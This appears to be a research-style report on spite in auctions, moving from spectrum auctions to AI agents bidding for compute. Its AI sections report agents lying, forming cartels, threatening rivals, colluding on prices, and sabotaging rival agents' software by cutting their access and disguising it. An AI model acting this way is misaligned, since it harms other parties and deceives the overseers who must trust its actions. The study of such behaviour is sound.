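Many countries have sold mobile-phone spectrum through the combinatorial clock auction, which reduces this risk. In the clock stage, bidders state how many items of each type they want as prices rise, until demand no longer exceeds supply. In the sealed stage that follows, each bidder can bid on as many packages as it likes. The auctioneer chooses the combination of bids with the highest total, and winners pay according to the rule above, sometimes with adjustments.

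Caps link the two stages, so a bidder that stopped asking for a second hour when the price passed $6 can't later bid $10 extra for that hour. If the clock stage ends with demand equal to supply, the caps also ensure that each bidder wins what it last asked for.

Janssen and Kasberger (2019) explain in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction* how a bidder can get around the caps. Suppose A and B compete for the four GPU-hours in such an auction. If both bid honestly, the clock stops just above $6, when A wants three hours and B wants one. The caps let B bid at most $6 + $5 + $2 = $13 more for four hours than for one, so A pays no more than the $13 it would pay if everyone were honest.

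But suppose B asks for all four hours until the price passes $6, then drops to one. The clock stops at the same price, but B can now bid about $18 more for four hours than for one. This bid raises A's price from $13 to almost $18, though it can't win because A has already bid about $18 for three hours in the clock stage.

B doesn't need to know A's values in advance. If A were weaker, the clock would stop with some hours unclaimed, and B could still bid its real values for them in the sealed stage. If A were stronger, the clock would continue, and B could bid honestly from then on.

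Janssen and Kasberger study two bidders with a form of costless spite: each wants the other to pay more. A bidder whose strength becomes known in the clock stage pays more in the sealed stage, so strong bidders have a reason to imitate weaker ones. As a result, no equilibrium can both reveal the bidders' values during the clock stage and always allocate efficiently. If the bidders are uncertain enough about each other, no symmetric equilibrium is efficient. In one example, misallocation can lose a fifth of the total value. Without the clock stage, an efficient equilibrium always exists, because bidders know too little about each other to raise their losing bids as much.

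*Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) gives an example of how large the price increase can be. Three identical bidders who know each other's values compete for six blocks of spectrum in two frequency bands. Each wins one block in each band, a package it values at 40.

| How the bidders behave | Price each winner pays |
|---|---|
| They bid their real values | 16.5 |
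| They are honest in the clock stage, then bid as high as the caps allow on larger packages they could use | 18 |
| They also do this for packages they have no use for | 23 |
| They also exaggerate their demand in the clock stage | at least 39 |

The caps on bids were meant to keep bidding truthful, but bidders can also use them to work out which bids can't win. Janssen and Karamychev (2016), in *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions*, point out that knowing this helps bidders raise their rivals' costs.

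However, the certainty depends on the other bidders bidding high enough for their own packages. If one bidder doesn't follow the reasoning, two bidders may win packages that are useless to them. With exaggerated clock bids, such a mistake could cost a bidder 59 or more.

Bidders may have practical reasons to take this risk. A telecom company that pays more for spectrum may find it harder to borrow for its network, which weakens it as a competitor. Shareholders may also judge managers by comparing what each company paid for similar spectrum. NERA, a consultancy that has advised bidders in more than ten auctions of this kind, says tactical bidding can improve a bidder's outcome in absolute terms or relative to its rivals. This supports the idea that some bidders care about relative results, but it doesn't show that they want to harm rivals for its own sake.

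### Israel, Switzerland and Austria

In the Israeli 5G auction of August 2020, Cellcom and its network partners paid 115 million shekels, Pelephone paid 88 million, and Partner and HOT Mobile together paid 62.38 million. Cellcom's group paid 84% more than Partner's, and Cellcom blamed the result on its rivals' wish to hurt it. Aradhye and colleagues describe Cellcom's bundle as inferior to Pelephone's, but Telecompaper's *Israeli mobile operators acquire 5G spectrum in tender* (2020) reports that all three groups received the same amount of spectrum. Any difference in quality presumably lay in the particular frequencies.

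In the 2012 Swiss auction, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for a bundle that Aradhye and colleagues again call inferior. Both countries used a combinatorial clock auction.

Unequal prices are weak evidence of spite, because the pricing rule can produce them even when everyone is honest. Suppose A and B again compete for four GPU-hours. Both value their first hour at $10 and their second at $9. A values a third and fourth hour at $6 and $5, while B values them at $2 and $1. Each wins two hours, for which A pays $2 + $1 = $3 and B pays $6 + $5 = $11. B pays more because A values additional hours more, and the rule doesn't use B's own bids to set B's price.

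Budget limits can have the same effect. A company that can't afford to bid high on large packages keeps its rivals' prices low, while its own price depends on what they can afford. Janssen and Karamychev warn that this can make payments extremely unequal. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* describes the effect of such limits on bidding as under-explored.

*Selling spectrum in the presence of shared networks* (Blumrosen and Solan, 2023) reports another complication in Israel's auction. The communications ministry made operators that share a network bid jointly, although each had to buy its own licence. This caused difficulties that may have affected how they bid. Solan also co-authored the 2025 theorem. Cellcom's accusation is more direct evidence of spite than the prices are, but the company had an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for a poor result.

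The evidence from Austria is better because it includes information about the bids. The 2013 auction raised €2 billion, which surprised the regulator, RTR, whose managing director for telecommunications blamed the bidders' "consistently offensive strategy". According to Janssen and Kasberger, RTR found that bidders asked for almost as much spectrum as the rules allowed during much of the clock stage. Most of the sealed bids were for very large packages that were unlikely to win but helped set other bidders' prices.

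The winners also paid roughly the final clock prices. If additional spectrum is worth less and less to bidders, honest bids should normally lead to lower payments than these. In the GPU example, A pays $13 for three hours when B is honest, but almost $18, the clock price for three hours, when B exaggerates. In a revised version of their paper, Janssen and Karamychev link high prices in Austria and the Netherlands to this sort of bidding.

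But the Austrian clock stage ended with spectrum unclaimed in important bands, so the caps didn't guarantee that high bids on large packages would lose. The British regulator Ofcom suggested that bidders may therefore have considered such bids risky. Janssen and Kasberger reply that in some of their equilibria, bidders create this excess supply themselves and still raise each other's prices. Both interpretations are plausible.

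The bidders may also have really wanted the large packages. A company can value extra spectrum just because its competitors won't have it, and a high bid would then be honest. Janssen and Kasberger acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that nobody can tell whether such auctions were efficient without knowing the bidders' values.

Austria used different formats for later sales: a simple clock auction in 2019 and, in 2020, an auction that combined a clock with bidding over several rounds (RTR, *Auction design options for the award of spectrum*, 2022). The 2022 document still lists the combinatorial clock auction as an option. Advice that RTR (2018) published before the 2020 sale gives a reason a regulator might keep it. Simpler rules give bidders more control over what they win, but bids on whole packages may be necessary if items are worth much more together than separately.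 The sequential mechanism has the same problem with an agent that needs two GPU-hours and has no use for one.

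## Whether AI agents behave spitefully

The evidence of spite so far comes from people and the companies they run. There is much less evidence of spite in AI agents. No published experiment has isolated it in a current language model, the kind of system behind most AI agents. Researchers have studied how these models bid, bargain and behave when their tasks conflict, but most of the apparent spite in those studies has a simpler explanation.

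### Where spite could come from

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. This definition includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups. It doesn't specify how much an agent would give up to do harm, so it covers both costless and weighted spite.

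Their main worry is training that rewards relative performance. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores. Rewarding an agent for its own score minus the average score of its n − 1 rivals is weighted spite with α = 1/(n − 1), or 1/2 in a group of three. An agent that learned this goal and carried it into the GPU auction would overbid even at some risk of a loss.

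Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are a subtler case. The rival's payoff there is −uᵢ, so an agent with weighted spite maximises

uᵢ − α · (−uᵢ) = (1 + α)uᵢ,

and plays exactly as a selfish agent would. Such training neither rewards spite nor discourages it, and the difference shows only when the agent later meets a situation that isn't zero-sum. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes a system that trains language models this way, by having a model play zero-sum games against itself to improve its reasoning.

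Training could also reinforce spite because other agents give way to spiteful ones. An agent known to accept losses in a conflict gets better terms, much as the spiteful second bidder in Fischer and colleagues' model profits from its reputation.

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and searching for situations that provoke spite so that training can penalise it. They are not confident that this would work on an AI whose training has otherwise failed to give it the intended goals. They also see some risk that a less spiteful AI would be easier to exploit. The obvious test would be to train otherwise identical models on relative and on absolute scores and see which harm a rival when they gain nothing by it. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

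The closest thing to a test of whether AI agents behave spitefully is Vending Bench Arena, where they run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic's model Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds there. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, that had neither. Claude's conduct looks more like greed than spite, because refusing a refund saves money and a cartel makes its other members richer too.

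AI agents may also learn spite by imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, and developers often train them further on human demonstrations and judgements. If the people who produced this data retaliate when it gains them nothing, a model may learn to do the same. People also tend to bid above their value in second-price auctions, so if models imitate people, they should tend to do so too, which the auction experiments can test.

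An owner can also tell an agent to be spiteful. To create bad actors for an experiment, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) used three prompts of increasing hostility. The first told the model to win at all costs, the second hinted that it should think about eliminating competitors, and the third explicitly told it to use the group's enforcement mechanism as a weapon. Only the last two come close to spite, because an agent told only to win may not care how the losers fare. An obedient agent takes on its owner's α regardless of its training, so we can infer little about what a model will do for a hostile owner from evidence that it is harmless by default.

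An agent may also harm a rival out of ordinary self-interest, because it expects to gain later from having weakened that rival. The same reasoning can also lead it to spare the rival. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold the same product at identical costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One explained that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. These agents looked ahead and concluded that sparing their rivals would be more profitable than hurting them, though with identical costs none had an obvious way to drive the others out.

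### Language models in second-price auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran auctions with three bidders, all copies of the same model. They gave each bidder an independently drawn private value between $0 and $49 and told it to maximise its expected profit. The table gives the results for second-price auctions. The average error is the average distance between bid and value, as a percentage of the average value. The last column excludes model bids within 2% of the bidder's value. The human figures are reconstructed from a published experiment.

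| Bidder | Average error | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | about 92% above value |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 81% below value |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | about two-thirds above value |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | all below value |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 94% below value |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | only one bid off by more than 2% |

Only Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid, and it too mostly underbid when the bidders' values were correlated. If these models had learned human spite along with human language, most of them should have overbid.

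Because the bidders didn't know one another's values, an agent with costless spite would have bid its exact value, so the experiment can detect only weighted spite. If every bidder had α = 0.1, bids in the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues found would average about $2 above value. GPT-5-mini's bids differed from its values by about five cents. Even if all of that were spite, its α would be only about 0.002. But the model had been told to maximise profit, so the result doesn't show how it would bid if its owner told it to ruin a rival.

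In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) asked models to write a short plan before each bid, which gives some idea of why they don't bid their value. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. The most common plan was to bid slightly less than the item was worth to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to bid below value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price auctions, so the payment rule seems to have had little effect on its plans.

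The plans to overbid also look like misreadings. In one, GPT-4o had a value of $14 and bid $14.50 "to increase chances of winning". The extra 50 cents could only win it auctions in which the price was above $14, and it would lose money on those. It wasn't trying to make anyone else pay more, either.

Plans are weak evidence about motives, though. A model's explanation may not match the computation behind its bid. The 18 features that Zhu and colleagues looked for in the plans also did not include a wish to raise a rival's price, so their scoring would have missed a spiteful plan unless it contained one of those features.

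Experiments that changed how the auction was presented give better evidence about spite. Zhu and colleagues also ran an ascending auction in which bidders could not see when others dropped out. A bidder there has the same information as in a sealed-bid auction and the same chance to push up the price, so a spiteful bidder should still have overbid. No bidder stayed in materially past its value. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the wording. When they described the sealed bid as the point at which the bidder would leave a rising auction, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average bid went from slightly above its value to slightly below it.

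In the sealed-bid auctions, explaining the rule also cut the average error, from $3.20 to $1.29. The prompt described what happens after winning and after losing, and pointed out that a bidder's own bid doesn't set the price it pays. This explanation could clear up a bidder's confusion, but it wouldn't remove a spiteful bidder's reason to overbid.

Newer models made few errors that spite could explain. Under the standard description, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by three cents on average. Under one rewording, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average error of $8.70 because it often worked out the correct bid for a first-price auction. Those bids were too low, whereas spite would have made them too high.

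Overbidding can have causes other than spite. Zhu and colleagues told models to act as if they would pay $6 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10. Claude 3.5 Haiku then bid $8.40 above its value on average, although the prompt contained nothing about hurting rivals. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* studies auctions in which the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each can only estimate that value. ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid so aggressively when their estimates were high that they suffered the winner's curse, in which the bidder with the most optimistic estimate wins and overpays. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the problem, so the models were more likely mistaken than malicious.

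### A bidding experiment that could detect spite

Kimbrough and Reiss's design for human bidders would also work for models. Suppose a model values the slot at $7 and learns that a rival has made a final bid of $10. The model may revise its own bid, and the winner will pay the second-highest bid.

- A spiteful model raises its bid to $9.99.
- A model that wants to win at any price bids more than $10.
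- A model that wrongly thinks the winner pays its own bid sees no point in raising a losing one.
- A kind model lowers its bid.

The usual instruction to maximise profit would not interfere with the test, because the model earns zero profit from any losing bid. A single high bid could still be an accident, so the experimenter would have to vary the rival's bid and check whether the model's bid moves with it.

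The other useful control is a computer opponent, as in Bartling and Netzer's experiment. A language model's usual rivals are also computers, so the experimenter would have to tell it who receives the profit if the rival wins. In one version a competing company would receive it, and in the other the rival bid would come from an old list and nobody would receive anything. If the model bids $9.99 in both versions, it isn't reacting to the rival's payoff.

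### Rejected offers and punishment

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Rejecting costs the responder its own share, so costless spite never leads to a rejection of a positive offer. Weighted spite can. A responder offered a share s gets s − α(1 − s) by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so it rejects any share below

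α/(1 + α).

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models what smallest share of sums from $10 to $10,000 they would accept, or advise a person to accept, and what they would offer as proposers. The third column below shows the value α would need for spite alone to explain the average answer.

| Model | Smallest acceptable share | Implied α | Share offered as proposer |
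|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.002 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.11 | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.13 | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 16.5% | 0.20 | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 0.57 | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 0.88 | 62.3% |

Mistral 7B offers the other player 62% on average, although the third column alone would suggest that it is very spiteful. A spiteful proposer would offer the least it thought the responder would accept, and no responder with an α below 1 requires more than half. The two models that look most spiteful as responders are also the two most generous proposers.

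A fixed α also implies the same minimum share for every sum, but DeepSeek's minimum falls by nearly seven percentage points each time the sum grows tenfold. The smaller Llama model sets its minimum at half in most settings but accepts almost anything when it plays for itself against another AI. These answers look more like borrowed ideas about fairness than a stable preference for the other player to lose. The models also only stated their minimums and never had an actual offer to reject.

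When dividing $10 with another AI, the larger Llama model offers about 92% if it plays for itself and about 20% if it advises a person. This is hardly spite, but it shows that a model's treatment of a rival can depend heavily on whether it is acting for someone else.

Punishment experiments have a similar problem. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watches one player divide 30 points with another and can give up some of its own points to cut the divider's earnings to zero. If it does this only after unfair divisions, it is enforcing a norm. It would be acting spitefully if it punished people who had divided fairly. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less and enforce norms less than ordinary models do. A purely selfish player would also cooperate and punish less, because giving and punishing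 cost it points.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

The most hostile behaviour appears in another of Anthropic's experiments, where nobody had told the agents to compete. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic let each group work for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

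The models consistently came into conflict. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. The models shut down rival programs, cut off rivals' access and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% ended in a truce. This figure slightly overstates how well the model behaved, because in some of those episodes one agent had locked the others out before reversing this. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust favoured measures likely to suit Rust, and when it won,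 the losers gave up their assignments.

The sabotage, though serious, doesn't meet either definition of spite. Only one version of the software could end up in use, so each agent could succeed only if the others failed. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to an agent and failing is worth 0. Locking out its rivals then raises the agent's own payoff, so a purely selfish agent would do it. Finding either kind of spite would require observing what an agent does to its rivals after its own version is safely installed, or after it has lost for good.

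The agents' behavior late in the episodes suggests little spite. Agents that had won by force sometimes restored their rivals' access, and agents that lost let the winner have the codebase. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. Spiteful retaliation is harder to rule out, since the agents believed they were under attack. Macé and colleagues would count retaliation as spite if the agent valued revenge for its own sake, but not if it only wanted the attacks to stop. The reasoning that Anthropic published suggests the agents wanted the attacks to stop. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access because the alternative was an endless fight that would leave the software unusable.

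Agents can also do a lot of damage without considering their rivals. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, but together they blocked nearly all of them.

An agent's motive for harming others matters to an operator choosing a mechanism, though it may not matter much to the victim. An agent that harms others only to finish its task will stop when the harm no longer helps, so it would report honestly in a threshold mechanism and would have no reason to raise another agent's price in a second-price auction.

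### The nearest thing to a direct measurement

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models choose how many points they and another model would receive. One set of options was:

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

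The last column follows from the definition of weighted spite. For example, moving from A to B lowers the model's own score by one point and the other model's by six, which is worthwhile if 6α is more than 1. After its initial choice, the model was told whether it was ahead or behind and could change its choice. It was then given an assumed choice by the other model and could change again. The experiment produced 896 conversations for each set of options.

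Some models gave up points to reduce a rival's advantage, while others maximised their own points. Most denied this tendency when asked directly, but several changed their choices once the setting became competitive. These results are the best available sign that some language models will accept a loss to put a rival at a disadvantage.

It still does not isolate spite. Option A leaves the model two points behind and B puts it three ahead, so a model that only dislikes being behind would also choose B. Telling a model that it is leading or trailing may also suggest that the aim is to win, and a model that chooses B for that reason is following what it takes to be its instructions. And because every option in this set gives the model a different number of points, an agent that is spiteful only when it loses no points by it would choose A, just like a selfish one.

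The study's scoring adds to the difficulty because a high value on one of its three scores can't be read as an estimate of α. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say this score measures how strongly a model puts its own points first, but their formula makes it highest when the model takes the fewest points for itself. They also say that earning more points widens the model's lead in the options above, but the lead grows from A to D as the model's points fall.

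Experiments on people offer a better design, the money-burning game, in which a player can destroy some of a partner's money. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová extended the game to separate spite from reciprocity and from a dislike of inequality, and found that reciprocity was the main reason people burned money. Nobody appears to have published such a test on language models. The partner would need to have done nothing to the model and have no more money than it does, and the experimenter would need to be able to lower the price of burning to zero. A model that burns money only when burning is free has costless spite, and the highest price a model will pay to burn money gives its α. The experimenter would also need to repeat the test with different owners' instructions, since a model that leaves the money alone by default might burn it when told that the partner works for a competitor.

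## Allocating shared compute and tools among AI agents

A designer can work out what a spiteful agent could do under a set of rules without knowing whether AI agents are spiteful. In 2026, researchers proposed several auctions for sharing AI capacity. Most extend the second-price auction and have the same weakness to spiteful bidding.

Companies that run language models mostly sell capacity at fixed prices. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) lists three kinds of offer: a dedicated machine, a reserved amount of capacity, and a standard tier of shared capacity whose speed depends on how busy the system is.

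### An auction for places in a queue

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users bid for faster service when requests pile up. The provider collects *n* requests into a batch. Each user bids the value of moving its request from the back of the batch to the front, and the value of any place in between is proportional to the number of requests behind it. The provider serves higher bids first and charges each user the value that the others lose because of its bid.

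If no two requests share any text, each user pays the sum of the bids for the requests behind its own, divided by n − 1. If the user had bid zero, each of those requests would have moved up one place, which is worth 1/(n − 1) of its bid. The table applies this price to our three agents, with one request each.

| Agent | Value and bid | Value of its place | Price | Payoff | Payoff if C bids 6.98 | Payoff if B bids 9.98 |
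|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| B | 7 | 3.50 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is last and pays nothing whether it bids $4 or $6.98, but the higher bid makes A and B each pay $1.49 more. B can also hurt A by raising its bid, even though B has won the middle place, but this exposes B to retaliation. If B bids $9.98 and C then bids $9.96, B pays $4.98 for a place worth $3.50.

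Harris and colleagues prove that honest bidding is a dominant strategy for selfish users and that no honest user loses by taking part, but the auction isn't spite-free truthful.

In a large batch, an agent can do much less harm for free. It can raise its bid only as far as the next higher bid, and each rival ahead pays only 1/(n − 1) of the increase. With 1,024 agents whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $12, the average gap between neighbouring bids is about a cent.

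Weighted spite doesn't shrink in this way, because a larger batch also contains more rivals to harm. If everyone else bids honestly, an agent with a value of $7 and α = 1/2 does best by bidding about $8.67, just as it would against one honest rival in a second-price auction. This bid costs the agent about 12 cents and its rivals about 58 cents in total.

A spiteful bidder can do more damage when other requests share text. If several requests begin with the same long document, the provider saves work by processing them together, so the auction keeps them next to one another and ranks each group by its average bid. Suppose A and C bid $10 and $4 for requests that share a document, while B has a separate request worth $5 to it. The group's average bid is $7, so B comes last. If B bids $6.98 instead of $5, it still comes last, but A and C each pay $1.98 more. Their combined payment rises by $3.96,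 twice B's increase, because getting ahead of the group would move B up two places.

In tests with made-up values and honest bids, the auction produced 12 to 18.6% more value than an order that grouped requests but ignored bids. Serving requests strictly by bid produced even more value, but it broke up the groups and made the average wait for a response up to 12 times as long.

### Matching requests to agents

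*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to match many requests with many agents that could serve them. A central hub predicts the quality, delay and cost of each pairing and picks the matching with the highest total value minus cost. Each client pays the cost of serving its request plus any value other clients lose because that request is served.

With one open place, this is a second-price auction. Suppose serving a client costs $1, and A and B value the place at $10 and $7. Without A, the hub would serve B and create $6 of net value. A therefore pays $6 + $1 = $7, which is B's bid. Clients may have less to lie about because the hub makes its own predictions, but a losing client can still raise a winner's price for free wherever its stated value enters the calculation.

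Liu and colleagues prove truthfulness only for clients and assume that the serving agents report their costs honestly. They report a 35% cut in average service cost from a test on conversations, but in their results for that test, IEMAS cost about 27% less than the cheapest alternative. On one of the other two tests, an alternative was slightly cheaper.

The same problem arises when the bidders are sellers. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) propose an auction in which model providers each offer a price and an expected quality. The best offer wins, and the user pays the winner an amount that leaves the user as well off as the second-best offer would have.

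In one example, the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. One provider can reach 70% at a cost of 25 cents, and the other can reach 50% at a cost of 50 cents. If both bid their real costs, the second provider's offer is worth 50 cents to the user after payment. The first provider wins, receives 90 cents and earns a profit of 65 cents. If the second provider instead offered to work for nothing, it would still lose, but the winner's profit would fall to 15 cents.

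### Agents that resell unfinished work

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents trade a task as they work on it. An agent buys the unfinished task, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. The table shows three pricing rules for a case where two agents bid $10 and $7 for the task.

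| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Harm an agent can do for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 7 | 10 | The loser can raise the buyer's price, and the buyer can cut the seller's income |
| Credit-conserving | 7 | 7 | The loser can raise the buyer's price, but the seller gains as much |
| First-price | 10 | 10 | None through a losing bid |

Under the second-price rule, the seller receives the winner's $10 bid, the winner pays $7, and the platform pays the $3 difference. The winner can hurt the seller by bidding $7.01 instead, since it still gets the task for $7 but the seller receives $2.99 less. Under the credit-conserving rule, a higher losing bid moves money from the buyer to the seller. Aradhye and colleagues' definition of costless spite doesn't cover this because another agent gains, but their extreme condition would rule it out.

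The first-price rule avoids these problems but isn't truthful. Gemp and colleagues prefer it because it needs no subsidy and passes more money back to earlier agents. On a research task, their first-price market succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same language model. They imposed honest bidding under the other two rules, so spiteful bids couldn't have appeared in those tests. They leave malicious bidding to future work.

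They also point out that exact copies of an agent drive its profit to zero, because the copies bid as much as the original. They conclude that no rational owner would copy its own agent. But a spiteful owner might copy a rival's agent. Neither the copy nor the original would then make a profit, and the attacker would lose only the cost of making and running the copy.

### Sharing capacity in proportion to bids

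The Kelly rule divides capacity among agents in proportion to their bids, and each agent pays its bid. According to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015), several distributed computing systems have used it. Agents bid well below their true values. Even so, *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Johari and Tsitsiklis that the rule has a single equilibrium, which achieves at least 75% of the best possible total value.

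Suppose A and B each value the whole machine at $10 and half of it at $5. In equilibrium, both bid $2.50, get half the machine and gain $2.50. Any other bid costs B money, so B would not change its bid if it harmed A only when doing so was free. But if B raises its bid to $2.75, it loses only about 1 cent, while A loses about 24 cents. An agent with α above 0.05 would raise its bid this way.

Harming rivals costs more for an agent that has no use for the machine, because the harm is all it gets for its money. *Efficiency of Adversarial Timeline Competition in Online Social Networks* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) analyses such an agent with a model that earlier researchers had used for denial-of-service attacks. The agent puts a weight of θ on its rivals' losses. Against two identical rivals, it stays out unless θ is above 1/2.

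With θ = 1 and the same two rivals, their formulas give a bid of about $2.22 for all three agents. A and B then gain only $1.11 each, while the operator's revenue rises from $5 to $6.67. Xu and colleagues conclude that the seller never earns less when the malicious agent takes part, so the seller may have little reason to stop the attack. With many rivals, the total value they receive is still at least 1/(1 + θ) or three quarters of the maximum, whichever is lower.

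These guarantees hold only in equilibrium, as *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) points out, so it matters how AI agents actually bid. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play under the Kelly rule. When prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled on the equilibrium bids.

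Another prompt included the explanation that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. It also included advice to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish exploitation. The agents then moved towards very low bids. One agent kept its bid at 0.1 although its opponent had bid 0.2, because it was still earning more than in equilibrium. With more than two agents, cooperation failed if they could see only the total of all bids.

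Yao and colleagues also tested retaliation in a game where agents choose how much to produce. After the researchers made one agent break a cooperative pattern, the other produced 5 units, although about 4.7 would have earned it the most. By the game's formula, this lowered its own score by about 0.1 points and its opponent's by about 1.8. It returned to cooperation as soon as the opponent cut its output, which suggests it was retaliating rather than acting on a lasting wish to do harm.

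### Money, repetition and ownership

In the theorem of Aradhye and colleagues, payoffs are in money, so an agent that overpays loses money. A company might instead give its agents tokens that expire at the end of the day. Suppose B is first in the order, the price is 8 tokens, and B has 8 tokens it can't use for anything else. B loses nothing by taking the slot, even if the slot is worthless to it. Threshold mechanisms protect A only if tokens have another use, for example if agents can save them or exchange them for money.

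When agents have budgets, raising a rival's price can also serve an agent's own interest. Harris and colleagues designed a bidding program that lowers its bids after overspending. Suppose A uses it, with a spending target of $5.50 per batch and a step size of 0.1. In the queue example, B's false bid of $9.98 raises A's price to $6.99, so A's program cuts its next bid by about 13%. If A's next request is worth $8, the program bids $6.96, and B, which lost nothing by lying in the first batch, profits in the second by getting ahead of A with an honest bid of $7.

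When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can learn how much they can safely exaggerate. In the queue, C could raise its bid a little in each batch until it overtakes B. It then pays $3.50 for a place worth $2 to it, losing $1.50. If B's value stays the same, C can bid just below B in every later batch and cost A and B nearly $1.50 each every time. This is harder if values change from one request to the next.

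Search-engine advertising, where the same companies bid against each other continually, has a similar problem. Aradhye and colleagues cite work by Zhou and Lukose showing that "vindictive" bidding there can leave no equilibrium in which each bidder sticks to a single bid. A threshold mechanism doesn't depend on hiding bids, which would slow probing but still let agents learn something from their own places and prices.

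Theorem 1 doesn't require a known distribution of values, but a designer needs one to set good prices or bonuses. Demand for AI capacity may change too quickly for old records to be a reliable guide, for example when a new model is released. Agents built on the same model may also want capacity at the same time, but the bonus auction and most fixed-price guarantees assume that values are independent.

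If one company owns all the agents, it doesn't care which of them pays. It can estimate what each job is worth and assign the slot without relying on the agents' reports. Spite among its agents would be a fault to correct, and the impossibility results would matter only when the company had to ask the agents what their jobs were worth.

Truthful allocation is harder when rival companies each own several agents, because the theorem covers only lies by one agent at a time. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) distinguishes principals, the real economic actors, from the identities visible to a mechanism. The theorem's guarantee is reliable only if each principal has one identity.

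### Copies that collect bonuses and places

Taking part under several identities is called a Sybil attack, a term that *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces to a 2002 paper by Douceur. AI agents make such attacks easy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an agent's capabilities can be copied at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that agents are distinct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, which security researchers could trace to only about 17,000 people. Many of those people may have had honest reasons to run several agents.

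Under the random order with a common price of $6, A and B each come first half the time, so A expects to gain $2 and B 50 cents. If B enters nine identities, one of them comes before A 90% of the time, which raises B's expected payoff to 90 cents and lowers A's to 40 cents. Because B gains, a selfish agent would do this even without being spiteful. If the slot were worth exactly $6 to B, the copies would still lower A's expected payoff but would not change B's.

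Copies do even more damage in the bonus auction. With three agents, B earned a bonus of 79 cents by bidding $7. If the operator kept the same bonus schedule, ten copies of B could collect $7.94 in total.

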